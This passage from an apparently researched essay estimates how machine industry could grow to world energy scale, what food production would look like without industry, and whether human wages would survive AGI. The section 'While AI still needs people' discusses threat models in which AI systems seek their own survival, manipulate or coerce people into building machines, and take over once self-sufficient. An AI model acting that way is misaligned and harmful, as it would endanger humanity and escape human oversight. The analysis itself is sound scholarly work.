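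The second point is stronger than the first. A doctor can try a chatbot for free and ignore its answer, but a steel mill owner who replaces the workforce has to buy the robots and bear the loss if they fail. AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, but doesn't consider them insurmountable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow start would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor right, because a technology can spread slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

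Binder answers that delay only postpones the explosion. If one country bans the robots, another will build them and grow rich, and the first will feel pressure to follow. He also doubts that a few hard-to-automate tasks could hold back the loop of machines building machines. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

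The arithmetic is right, but it treats workers as interchangeable and easy to move. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot does 99 per cent of the work, but somebody still has to be there to do the rest. He also recalls writing about a company whose delivery robots were carrying lunches around a university campus and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from everywhere. Lee suspects repairs, maintenance and thin profit margins held it back, none of which is included in a calculation of how fast factories could copy themselves.

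### From data centres to the scale of world energy use

The effect of these disagreements is easiest to see by starting from the 55 GW that data centres drew in 2025 and counting the doublings to the world's 19 TW. The ratio is

19,000 ÷ 55 ≈ 345 ≈ 2^8.4

so data centres, together with whatever industry grew up around them, would need to double 8.4 times to use as much energy as the whole world does now.

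| Doubling time | Years needed | Where such a pace might come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.4 | Binder's automated economy, reinvesting nearly everything |
| 3 years | 25 | The same economy, with present working hours and some consumption |
| 10 years | 84 | Growth of 7 per cent a year, which China exceeded for about three decades |

The IEA's projection for data centres in 2030 implies a doubling time of 4.8 years. If that pace continued, data centres would reach the target in about 40 years.

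The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. Starting from only the 17 GW of the largest AI data centres adds fewer than two doublings. Matching the world's present electricity use, rather than its total energy use, would take only about six doublings from the 2025 figure. In Binder's model of the transition, new industry reaches the scale of present energy use in four to five years, faster than any row of the table, because it can use all existing heavy industry from the first day.

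Steady doubling also gives little warning. An AI economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from 6 per cent of the world's current energy use to 100 per cent in four years. After thirteen more doublings, it would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though waste heat would become a serious problem long before that. Real growth would be less smooth, and the new energy might come from new power plants without reducing anyone's supply. But an industry of that size could compete with people for land and materials in a way that today's data centres cannot.

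### While AI still needs people

Until machines can build and maintain more machines without human help, an AI that harmed the people who maintain it would endanger itself. Power stations break down, chips fail, and robots can't yet do most of the repairs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has proposed the arrival of a "self-sufficient AI population" as the milestone for the end of this dependence. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and factories that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

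An AI that wanted to survive would have to reach that point before it killed everyone. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* uses the same reasoning to argue that progress in robotics is a measure of how close AI is to a lasting takeover. People would have this protection whether the AI was friendly or indifferent to them, since it relies only on the AI's interest in keeping itself running. Even an indifferent AI would have a reason to keep farms and water supplies running for its workers.

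The need for human workers may not protect many people, however. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough to fill the gaps in a largely automated economy, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world. Even that would be less than 2 per cent of humanity. AI systems could also control the workers they need. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world while people still did key physical tasks, or could manipulate or coerce people into building the machines that would replace them.

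People would probably end AI's dependence on human workers themselves, for profit. Chip factories, for example, depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Lee guesses that if everyone in the industry vanished and left only the equipment and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI companies badly want more chips, so they have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work much of it out by trial and error.

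They also disagree about robot hardware. Lee considers the human hand far ahead of any robot's in touch and durability. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited mainly by the intelligence controlling them, and Binder agrees that cruder hands would do for most work. He notes that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. This is good evidence that a clever controller can make up for a simple gripper, but it does little to answer Lee's worry about a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. Cotra adds that AI might bypass robots by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, but nobody has shown how to build one.

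Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Material bottlenecks determine how long machine industry would take to grow, but when that growth would start is much less certain. If machines could do all the physical work in 2036, Cotra's median, and Binder is right about what follows, new industry would use as much energy as the whole world does now by about 2041. With Lee's median and a doubling every three years from today's data centres, this would happen around 2100. It could also plausibly happen before 2041 or after 2100, since Cotra thinks self-sufficiency could come sooner than her median, and on Lee's view it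 might never come.

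## What people need to live, and whether today's tools would supply it

The bodies of eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the world's energy supply. But people depend on fields, pumps and factories to turn energy into food, clean water and medicine, so keeping them alive takes more than supplying that much energy.

| | Per person | Eight billion people | What the figure covers |
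|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy needed | 2,100 kcal a day | 800 GW | Bare minimum |
| Food energy supplied | 2,960 kcal a day | 1.1 TW | Present supply, including waste |
| Household water | 50 litres a day | 150 km³ a year | Modest drinking, cooking and washing |
| Farm water | 1,000 litres a day | 2,900 km³ a year | Present use |
| Cropland | 0.19 hectares | 1,600 million hectares | 2023 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 15 kg a year | 119 million tonnes a year | Forecast for 2020 |
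| Farm fuel | 14 kg of oil a year | 111 million tonnes a year | 2018 |
| Electricity | 460 W | 3.7 TW | Present use for all purposes |
| All energy | 2,400 W | 19 TW | 2025 |

The cropland figure comes from *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), a data release by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The food supply figure is also the FAO's, as reported by BusinessMirror, a Philippine newspaper. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that farming takes 72 per cent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water people withdraw each year. The older figures for fertiliser and farm fuel come from *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). World electricity use is calculated from the IEA's figures for how much data centres use and their share of the total.

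The need for medicines and spare parts can't be expressed as an amount per person, because a shortage of one item can matter more than plenty of the rest. More than eight million people have type 1 diabetes, and most of them would die within weeks without insulin. Similarly, a tractor with a broken fuel pump won't run, no matter how much diesel its owner has.

Even when land, sunlight and tools produce enough food for everyone, there is no guarantee that everyone eats. The average food supply is about 40 per cent above the minimum, yet FAO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) estimates that 645 million people, 7.8 per cent of humanity, went hungry in 2025. A third of the world could not afford a healthy diet.

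### How much sunlight farming occupies

Averaged over day and night, the seasons and the weather, about 180 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground. The world's cropland therefore receives

1.6 × 10¹³ m² × 180 W/m² ≈ 2,900 TW

Cropland receives about 3,600 times as much energy from sunlight as human bodies use, and 150 times the world's energy supply. Pasture covers twice as much land as cropland, and together they receive about 8,600 TW, nearly 11,000 times what human bodies use.

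Very little of this light becomes food. Plants can use only about half the wavelengths in sunlight, and even a healthy crop stores only one or two per cent of the energy that reaches it while it grows. Fields are also bare for part of the year, and people don't eat the straw or roots.

The cereal harvest can be used to check the overall efficiency. *Геополитическите и климатичните рискове пред световния пазар на храни растат*, an article on the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg, reports an FAO forecast of 2.98 billion tonnes for 2026. Cereals take up 47 per cent of cropland, according to the grain-trade publication Miller Magazine. At about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the grain stores energy at an average rate of 1.4 TW, on land that receives about 1,350 TW of sunlight. About a thousandth of the sunlight's energy therefore ends up in the grain.

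People eat less than half of the world's cereal harvest. Shared out equally, it would give everyone nearly 3,600 kilocalories a day. But according to Miller Magazine, cereals supply only 45 per cent of the energy in people's diets, or about 1,330 kilocalories a day. Animals eat much of the rest, and some becomes motor fuel, beer, seed or waste. Only part of what the animals eat comes back as meat, milk and eggs.

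If people ate the grain themselves and wasted none of it, 435 million hectares of cereals, a little over a quarter of present cropland, would provide everyone with 2,100 kilocalories a day. That diet would lack vitamins and leave no reserve for a bad year. The land would still receive almost 800 terawatts of sunlight, about a thousand times the power human bodies use. Shading or building over that much farmland could therefore starve people even if they still had 800 gigawatts of power, the amount their bodies need.

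These ratios reflect how plants grow, not a law of physics. Bacteria that feed on hydrogen can make edible protein, and solar panels could power the hydrogen production on much less land than a field of beans. Moersdorf and colleagues list such foods among possible responses to a disaster that blocks the Sun, but warn that most of these responses need working industry. These foods would save land but make people more dependent on factories.

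### What the tools depend on

Hand tools need the least from outside the farm. A hoe or a sickle needs only a person to swing it, and a village blacksmith can mend it with scrap metal. Draft animals also need little from outside, since they eat grass and straw and breed their own replacements.

Farmers can save some of their harvest to plant the next year, but many in rich countries buy new seed every season. Most maize now grows from hybrid seed, whose offspring yield less than the parent plants. Four companies sell about half the world's seed and almost two-thirds of its farm chemicals, according to *Producir más alimentos no basta para acabar con el hambre* (2026), an account of an FAO report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that if those companies stopped supplying seed, there might not be enough seed of traditional varieties to plant all of today's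 cropland.

Tractors, pumps and nitrogen fertiliser depend on a steady supply of fuel, electricity or gas. Factories make the fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually obtained from natural gas. Farmers have to buy it again every year. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much yields would change between the heaviest and lightest use of each input, with everything else held constant. Maize yields would fall by 40 per cent without irrigation, wheat yields by 45 per cent without nitrogen, and soya yields by 36 per cent without machinery.

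Software and satellites matter less to the crop. People farmed for thousands of years without weather satellites, and losing them would mainly make farming less precise. However, some newer tractors won't start if their software fails.

The volume of trade in food has more than doubled in 25 years, according to *More food, longer supply chains, new vulnerabilities reshape global agrifood systems* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM. Miller Magazine reports that much of North Africa and the Near East imports over half its cereals. Countries there could not feed themselves by going back to older tools, even if the world as a whole could.

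A partial loss of inputs first raises prices, which can increase hunger even if every field and tractor still works. ABC Color reports that disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 raised energy and fertiliser prices. FAO now expects 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030, compared with 503 million in its forecast without the conflict.

### What happens to harvests without industry

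The most detailed study of a complete loss comes from Moersdorf and colleagues, several of whom belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that plans for global food crises. They asked what would happen to maize, rice, soya and wheat if electricity failed everywhere and stayed off. The cause could be a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a cyberattack, or a pandemic deadly enough to keep people away from power stations.

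They divided the world into grid squares about nine kilometres across and compared yields in places that use different amounts of nitrogen, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. Their model also allows for climate and soil. It has the form

ln(yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is an input or a local condition and each β measures its effect. The researchers fitted the model to 80 per cent of the squares, tested it on the other 20 per cent, and then set the inputs to what farmers would have after the disaster.

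In the first year, farmers still have diesel, but they have no electric pumps and only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticide. After that they have no tractors, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide, so they plough with cattle and spread the manure on their fields.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
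| Soya | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

The places that now use the most machinery and fertiliser would lose the largest share of their yields. Yields would fall by about 26 per cent in Africa and eventually by nearly 48 per cent in North America, with losses of up to 75 per cent in parts of Central Europe.

The true losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no worldwide data on seed, tools or farmers' skills, and most of what they left out would increase the losses. Their model also implies that rice would yield over 10 per cent more without pesticides, which is hard to believe and may understate the loss of rice. An earlier study assumed that yields would fall by 60 per cent, to pre-industrial levels.

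Working animals would be another problem. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one animal can work five hectares, so farming all present cropland would take about 320 million animals. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, more than enough, but few have ever pulled a plough. People would also have to make the ploughs and harnesses without electricity, in about a year.

The food also has to reach people. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) modelled how the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce depend on one another, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. It found that a cyberattack on the American grid would seriously disrupt the food supply but might not cause famine if people shared food fairly, while an electromagnetic pulse whose damage took a year to repair could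 cause widespread famine. One country's blackouts are weak evidence that the model is right about a year-long outage, but the finding about sharing fits what happened in Cuba, where rationing made a large difference.

### Cuba and the world's small farms

Until 1990, the Soviet Union supplied Cuba with cheap oil, fertiliser, machinery and grain, largely in exchange for sugar. When that trade collapsed, Cuba's imports of fuel and fertiliser fell by more than half within a few years. Food energy available per person dropped from about 2,900 kilocalories a day to under 1,900 in 1993. Adults lost about five kilograms on average, and poor diets contributed to an epidemic of nerve damage that affected some 50,000 people.

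Cuban farmers roughly doubled the number of working oxen, people in cities grew vegetables on vacant plots, and the government rationed food. Cuba avoided mass starvation, but it still had some oil and went on importing much of its food, which the world as a whole could not do. North Korea lost Soviet support at about the same time, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. Floods and bad policy contributed to that famine, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the number of deaths depends on more than the size of the loss.

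Small farms offer evidence from societies that have not collapsed. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* counts almost 500 million farms smaller than two hectares. They work 9 per cent of the world's farmland and produce about 16 per cent of its dietary energy. An FAO background paper finds that they produce nearly 60 per cent of the food in poorer countries. Our World in Data cites an earlier estimate that small farms produce 29 per cent of crop calories on 24 per cent of the land. It adds that they tend to produce more per hectare than large farms, but less per worker.

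These farms prove that people can grow a lot of food on small plots without much machinery, but not that they could do it without industry. India and China have over half the world's farms, and small farmers in both countries use a great deal of factory-made fertiliser and pumped water. In sub-Saharan Africa, where many farmers lack these, yields fall far short of what the land could produce, and FAO blames limited access to inputs, credit and markets.

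Small farmers are often hungry. If each of their farms supports four or five people, they and their families make up at least a quarter of humanity, but they grow only about a sixth of the world's food calories. Many must buy food, so even they depend on other people's farms.

### How many people each set of tools could feed

Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, calculated upper limits on how many people present farmland could feed. The limit was 8 to 20 billion with unlimited factory-made fertiliser and 3 to 14 billion with organic fertiliser alone.

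The ranges are so wide mainly because the total depends on what people eat. Animal protein lowers it when livestock eat crops that people could have eaten. *Sustainably feeding the world requires efficient nitrogen use*, from INRAE, the French research institute where one of the two is employed, adds that livestock can raise the total if they eat only grass and crop residues. The limits account for a shortage of nitrogen but not for a loss of tractors, pumps or transport.

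The cereal harvest gives a rough estimate of how many people could be fed by farming with oxen, hand tools and manure. If the harvest forecast for 2026 were cut by Moersdorf and colleagues' long-term losses, and barley and other coarse grains lost the same share as maize, about 1.6 billion tonnes would remain. If people ate all of it, 7.4 billion could have 2,100 kilocalories a day. If the loss were 60 per cent, as in the older estimate, and a third of the remaining grain were kept for seed or lost to rats and rot, the harvest would feed 3.6 billion. Potatoes, beans, oil crops and grazing animals would add to both figures.

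Without draft animals, labour would run short before land did. Suppose a person with a hoe can farm half a hectare and harvest a tonne of grain per hectare, a typical yield on poor soils without fertiliser. The harvest would feed 2.3 people. FAO reports that 892 million people worked in agriculture in 2022, and at this rate they could feed about 2 billion. Feeding everyone would take 3.5 billion farmers, almost the entire world workforce, and slightly more cropland than there is.

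| What people still have | People it could feed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Today's tools and fertiliser | 8 to 20 billion | Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui |
| Today's tools, organic fertiliser only | 3 to 14 billion | Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui |
| Oxen, hand tools and manure | 3.6 to 7.4 billion | Cereals alone, eaten directly |
| Hoes, with today's number of farmers | 2 billion | Half a hectare each |

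Some people who debate superintelligence online are much more pessimistic. They argue that machines would take the concentrated sources of energy, such as oil fields, and leave people with wood. In their view, science and transport would then collapse, farming would return to the methods used before the Industrial Revolution, and about 90 per cent of people would starve.

The figure probably comes from the population in 1750, which was about 800 million, or a tenth of today's. But farmers then worked perhaps a quarter as much cropland as farmers do now, and they lacked modern crop varieties and modern knowledge of soil and disease. Even by the lowest estimate, farming today with oxen and hand tools would feed 45 per cent of the current population. For 90 per cent to starve, more than three-quarters of the grain grown this way would also have to rot, burn or fail to reach people.

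A death toll of 90 per cent is possible, but it would take a collapse of transport and public order as well as the loss of energy. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that countries often ban food exports when they fear a shortage, which can cause hunger even when the world has enough food. Most people live in cities, far from where grain is grown. Fighting could also destroy crops and drive farmers away at planting time.

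The claim also assumes that people would keep almost no concentrated energy. Farm machinery burns about 150 GW of fuel, and making the world's nitrogen fertiliser takes roughly another 160 GW, together only 1.6 per cent of the energy people use now. Food processing, transport and cooking take several times more, but a society that lost most of its energy could still farm much as it does today if it gave farms priority.

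*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) is at the optimistic extreme, concluding that methods without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. A later study by Moersdorf and colleagues, which Denkenberger also worked on, projects much lower yields. Both can be right, because people could respond to lower yields by planting more land, eating crops they now feed to animals, and using new foods such as nutrients extracted from leaves. The FAO estimates that restoring abandoned cropland alone could feed hundreds of millions of people. But a hungry population might not have enough time to carry out these measures.

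### How long the tools would last

Stored supplies would run out at very different times. City water would fail first, within days of losing electricity, because it depends on pumps to maintain pressure. A person can live only about three days without water. The world's food reserves would last four to seven months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, and its spare fertiliser equals about six weeks of normal use. They estimate above-ground diesel stocks at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, enough to run farm machinery for about 16 months if nobody else used any.

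Machines would outlast their fuel supply. A tractor can work for decades with regular repairs, and mechanics could keep some of the world's tractors running for years by stripping parts from the others. Cubans have kept American cars from the 1950s on the road this way. Electrical equipment is harder to improvise. Many large power transformers are built to order, so making one takes 12 to 24 months even when industry works normally. Without industry, nobody could replace one that burned out.

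Wood could provide some heat. The world has about half a hectare of forest per person, and if each hectare grows a tonne or two of dry wood a year, each person could burn enough for a few hundred watts without shrinking the forest. That would be enough to cook and to heat a small room, but much of the forest is far from most homes, in places like Siberia and the Amazon. Medicines would be harder to replace, because many drugs keep for only a few years and a village cannot make insulin or most antibiotics.

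Farming with hand tools and draft animals could continue indefinitely, but it is doubtful that it could feed everyone. It could do so only if people ate nearly all the grain themselves, shared it across borders and finished retraining hundreds of millions of farmers and animals before the diesel ran out. If yields fell by the larger estimate, cereals grown this way would support less than half of humanity. Tractors, pumps and fertiliser can support everyone using only a small share of the world's energy. But they also depend on refineries, ammonia plants and spare-parts factories, so people who wanted to keep using them would have to maintain an industrial economy or be able to buy from one.

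## Whether people could earn a living by trading with AI

People who can't make their own insulin or tractor parts have to buy them, and most people get the money by working. They might still be able to sell their work even if AI did every job better than any person. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

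### Comparative advantage

Suppose there are only two kinds of work, writing reports and making deliveries.

| Worker | Reports in an hour | Or deliveries in an hour | Reports given up per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The AI is better at both. But it gives up a whole report for each delivery it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report, so she has a comparative advantage in deliveries. If they trade at half a report per delivery, she earns two reports for an hour of driving, when she could have written only one in that time. The AI gives up half a report for each delivery, instead of the whole report it would lose by making the delivery itself. Both gain at any exchange rate between a quarter of a report and one report per delivery.

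Her comparative advantage doesn't determine whether she can buy food. The AI would never trade more than one report for a delivery, so she can earn at most four reports an hour, which the AI could write in 2.4 minutes. If an hour of the AI's time costs $500, her wage can reach $20 an hour. If that cost falls to 10 cents, her comparative advantage stays the same, but she can earn at most 0.4 cents an hour, or about 3 cents for an eight-hour day.

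*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* compares people in a world of advanced AI to poor countries, which remain useful trading partners even though rich countries can do everything more efficiently. The comparison is fair, but many people in those countries go hungry. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and still earn only a fraction of what they do now.

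Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts that Ricardo, testifying to Parliament in 1819, dismissed fears that machinery would hurt workers, but accepted two years later that it could.

### Scarce compute

Noah Smith's argument for well-paid human work depends on AI's time staying expensive. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines that an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. The compute that runs the AI doctor could earn $2,000 in that hour if it were used for electrical engineering instead. Its owner would give up $1,000 by using it for medicine, so the patient sees the human doctor.

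Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society will always find more valuable things for AI to do. If income per person reached $10 million a year, he wrote, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut. He also said that the future he described was possible but not guaranteed.

Smith is right that the owners of AI will always have to choose between uses for it. But the next-best use might not be worth much. Once millions of AIs are designing circuits, one more might add very little, so its owner would lose little by having it see patients instead.

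Restrepo works out how much a unit of compute would be worth in the long run. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy and food. Other work is "supplementary", perhaps including hospitality and crafts. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + cH)

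Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one worker at the task that machines find hardest, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's effect, so better machines make workers more valuable. After AGI they simply add together. In a competitive market, each worker earns what she adds to output:

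wage = A × c

A worker can't earn more than the value of the compute that her work saves. This limit also applies to people in supplementary jobs, because employers would automate those jobs if they had to pay more.

In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level, A, rather than rising without limit or falling to zero, so the model supports neither Smith nor his critics on the price. If AI also does scientific research, A is multiplied by a growing level of technology, and wages grow with it. Even then, labour's share of national income approaches zero as compute grows. Given 3.6 billion workers and the estimates Restrepo cites for the computing power of one brain, this share would fall below half once the world had 3,600 to 360,000 times as much compute as in 2025.

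Restrepo explains why AI and people would not each specialise, although Ricardo's theory seems to imply that they should. If AI wrote all the reports and people made all the deliveries, every new data centre would add reports while the number of deliveries stayed the same. An economy that needs both would soon have far too many reports, so AI would have to make deliveries as well. Restrepo adds that the textbook theory never required both sides to specialise, because a country much larger than its trading partner often makes both goods. Once AI made deliveries, the cost of an AI delivery would set the price of every delivery. In the example, people would receive a full report per delivery, the best price the theory allows, but an hour's work would still buy only 2.4 minutes of AI time.

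If only compute and human skill are scarce, workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could retreat to a zone without AGI, though some workers could still earn less.

### What it costs to replace a worker

The wage in Restrepo's formula depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person, which nobody knows. Hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second costs about $3,300 by Binder's figures, or 9 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. If matching a worker takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the hardware costs 94 cents an hour. If it takes 10¹⁸, the hardware costs $94 an hour. Electricity adds to the cost, as does a robot body for physical work. While chips are scarce, their owners can also charge more than the chips cost to make. But manufacturers would keep building chips as long as this was profitable, and the hardware is likely to get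 cheaper.

Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, guesses that AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run. His main point is that three things economists believe can't all be true of AGI:

- Extra workers find new and useful things to do, so labour keeps its value.
- When people want more of a product, manufacturers make more of it at a lower cost.
- The world economy does not grow by more than 100 per cent a year.

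AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. If new uses for it appeared faster than factories could build it, its price would stay high and people could earn a living alongside it. If factories outpaced new uses, its price would fall towards the cost of chips and electricity, and human wages would fall too. Byrnes thinks new uses and production would both grow very quickly, so he gives up the third belief and expects explosive growth. He doesn't say which would grow faster, though that would decide wages. He also considers the discussion somewhat irrelevant, because he expects AGI to take over.

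### How wages might change along the way

Wages could rise for years before they fell. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models an economy in which production requires every kind of task, and machines take over the tasks in order of difficulty. As long as enough tasks need a person, workers are scarce, and adding machines makes workers more valuable. Once machines can do every task, a worker adds no more to output than an equivalent amount of machinery.

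| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

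With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, wages after the collapse are a little over a third of their original level. The economist Philip Trammell argues that this level is arbitrary, because how much a person would produce relative to machines in a fully automated economy cannot be inferred from today's economy. He says an equally reasonable method could produce almost any figure, and reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that their method had no particular justification.

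Even if the figure were right, the effect would depend on who took the pay cut. At today's prices, most Americans could still buy enough food on a third of their income, but a labourer who already spends half of her income on food could not.

Wages collapse later, or never, if people refuse to automate some jobs. Korinek and Suh suggest that people may want to keep human priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. A government could also deliberately slow automation. In their simulation, wages then grow indefinitely, but output is eventually a tiny fraction of what it would have been under full automation.

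In Restrepo's model, the speed of the change also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, workers have time to change jobs. If it is the quality of algorithms, wages can drop suddenly when better ones are developed, while people whose jobs machines can't yet do earn a temporary premium. An article in Fortune (2026) suggests that the present is closer to the second case, citing the high pay of electricians and plumbers who build data centres. This is weak evidence, because a construction boom raises electricians' pay whatever AI can do.

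In Korinek and Suh's simulation, if a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. The fixed supply limits how much equipment is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces investment.

### Land

Matthew Barnett puts a fixed factor at the centre of his argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. A subsistence wage is the lowest on which a person can stay alive. He starts from a standard formula for output:

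Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

A is now the level of technology, L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together would double output. But investment can't increase W. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

wage = ∂Y/∂L = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ

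If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by

nᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ = n⁻ᶜ

Since c is positive, the wage falls. There are more workers and machines, but each has less land to work with. The table shows how much the wage falls for a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, with no change in technology.

| Growth in labour | Growth in capital | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|
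| 10-fold | None | 40% |
| 1,000-fold | None | 6% |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 50% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 25% |

Wages fall most steeply when AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett thinks this could happen because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But he notes that AI would help to build factories and railways, so capital might not lag far behind.

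Land alone has a weaker effect, and better technology can offset it. With these exponents, doubling the level of technology, A, would offset a thousandfold increase in labour and capital. If labour and capital doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7 per cent a year to keep wages steady. That is much faster than today's rate, but AI researchers might achieve it for a while. Barnett considers it plausible that wages would keep rising for many years after AGI.

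He thinks this can't last, because physics limits how productive any technology can be. Growth in A of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The example shows that technical progress must slow down at some point, but not that it will in the next few centuries.

Once progress slows, each additional AI pushes wages down further. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting labor shortage raised wages again. With AI there is no such floor, because owners would keep adding AIs as long as each one earned its upkeep, which might be much less than a person's.

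People would be at a large disadvantage in competing with AI for land. The 0.19 hectares of cropland that each person now relies on would produce about 68 kilowatts if covered with solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. That would power nearly a hundred of today's 700-watt AI chips, or 3,400 minds as efficient as a human brain. To keep the land for growing food, a person would have to pay as much for it as those machines could earn from it.

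Still, the formula doesn't predict starvation as readily as this comparison suggests. If labour and capital grew in proportion to energy use until they needed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, they would grow about 9,000-fold and the wage would fall by 60 per cent. The wage would fall no further because the formula keeps land's share of income at a tenth, however scarce land becomes. If the land needed for crops and machines couldn't be reduced, landowners would take a growing share of income and wages would fall much further.

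Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds are his own judgement rather than a result of the model, and they also take into account laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which people don't yet trust AI to manage things.

### When wages would rise instead

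Trammell examines what has to be true for full automation to lower wages. He argues that if a robot can do a day's work on a kilowatt-hour of electricity, power stations will be able to charge a lot for that kilowatt-hour. This is his reply to the common argument that nobody will hire people if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour. Adding robots is like adding people, and a larger population doesn't make everyone poorer if equipment grows in proportion and natural resources aren't scarce.

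In Trammell's simplest model, output is AK + BL, where K is capital, including robots, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. The wage is B, so adding robots does not change it. If people and machines are even slightly more productive together than apart, more machines raise wages. Wages reliably fall only if robots are close substitutes for people and something like land limits the whole economy. Trammell considers land a weak constraint at present, because natural resources receive a fairly small share of income.

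Barnett commented that these are almost exactly his own conditions, and that he finds them more plausible. He and Trammell differ mainly over how scarce natural resources would become. Trammell's view is well supported for an economy not much larger than today's, but is less informative about one that has grown a thousandfold.

Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Suppose capital can either help people work or produce things on its own, and the second use improves much faster. Investors would then move money from tools for people to machines that work without them. Steel that might have gone into a farmer's tractor would go into a robot. In the extreme case, people would keep only the few tools that were still worth more in their hands, and their wages would fall towards zero.

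Another reply to Barnett is that AI is capital rather than extra labour. Power looms replaced weavers and containers replaced dockers, yet wages rose throughout the industrial era. People might likewise become managers of AI workers, and later something like a board of directors for the whole economy. This could describe the next few decades well. But whether AI is capital or labour matters less than whether any necessary task still needs a person. Power looms still needed operators, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model, which also treats AI as capital, wages collapse once AI can do every task.

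An economy's customers don't have to be workers, so it could run even if most people were too poor to buy anything, though some people doubt this. Binder's automated economy uses most of its output to build more machines, and the rest could go to a small number of owners.

### What happened to horses

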